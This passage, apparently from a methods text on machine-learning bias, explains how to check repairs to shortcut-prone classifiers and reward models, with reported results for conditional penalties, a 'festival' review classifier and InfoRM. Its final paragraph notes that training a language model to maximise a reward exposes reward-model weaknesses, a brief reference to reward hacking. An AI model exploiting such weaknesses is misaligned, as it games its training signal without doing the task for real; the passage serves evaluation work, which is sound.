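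The first step in checking a repair is to repeat the intervention that revealed the problem, using texts that played no part in the repair. If the training data included edited texts, somebody else should make the new edits, because the model may have learned to recognise the first editor's style. Yang and colleagues report that CausalRM's average reward hardly varies with length, but this doesn't isolate the effect of length, because they compared existing responses, which also differ in content. Rewriting each response twice, as Reber and colleagues do, would come closer to isolating it.

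The analyst also has to check that the task's own variables still affect the answer, since a model that guesses at random has no bias. Wang and colleagues trained models to judge film reviews with data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as music. For the reviews that mentioned music, they measured accuracy and the tendency to answer "positive", where zero means no bias:

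| Reward model | Bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.5 | 74.0% |
| Conditional penalty | 2.9 | 55.7% |
| Unconditional penalty | 9.5 | 88.4% |

The conditional penalty removed most of the bias but left the model's accuracy only slightly above chance. On restaurant reviews, the same penalty reduced bias and raised accuracy to almost 100%, so success on one dataset is weak evidence of success on another. The corresponding check for the festival classifier is to reverse the opinion in a review while keeping the word "festival". The score should change at least as much as it did before the repair.

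A repaired model may also have replaced one shortcut with another. A classifier that no longer responds to "festival" may respond more strongly to "premiere" or "jury", which also indicate that a review came from source A. To detect this, the analyst can test the model on reviews from a source where the usual correlation is reversed, and then edit the words that the misclassified reviews share.

Reward models also need to be tested by training a language model with them, because training to maximise a reward exposes weaknesses that ordinary test pairs don't. Yang and colleagues tested InfoRM, which is designed to filter irrelevant information out of a reward model. On maths problems similar to those in training, it ranked pairs of solutions almost as accurately as the standard reward model (66.1% against 67.9%). But when they used it to train a language model, the language model's accuracy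 fell from 66.9% to 48.0%.
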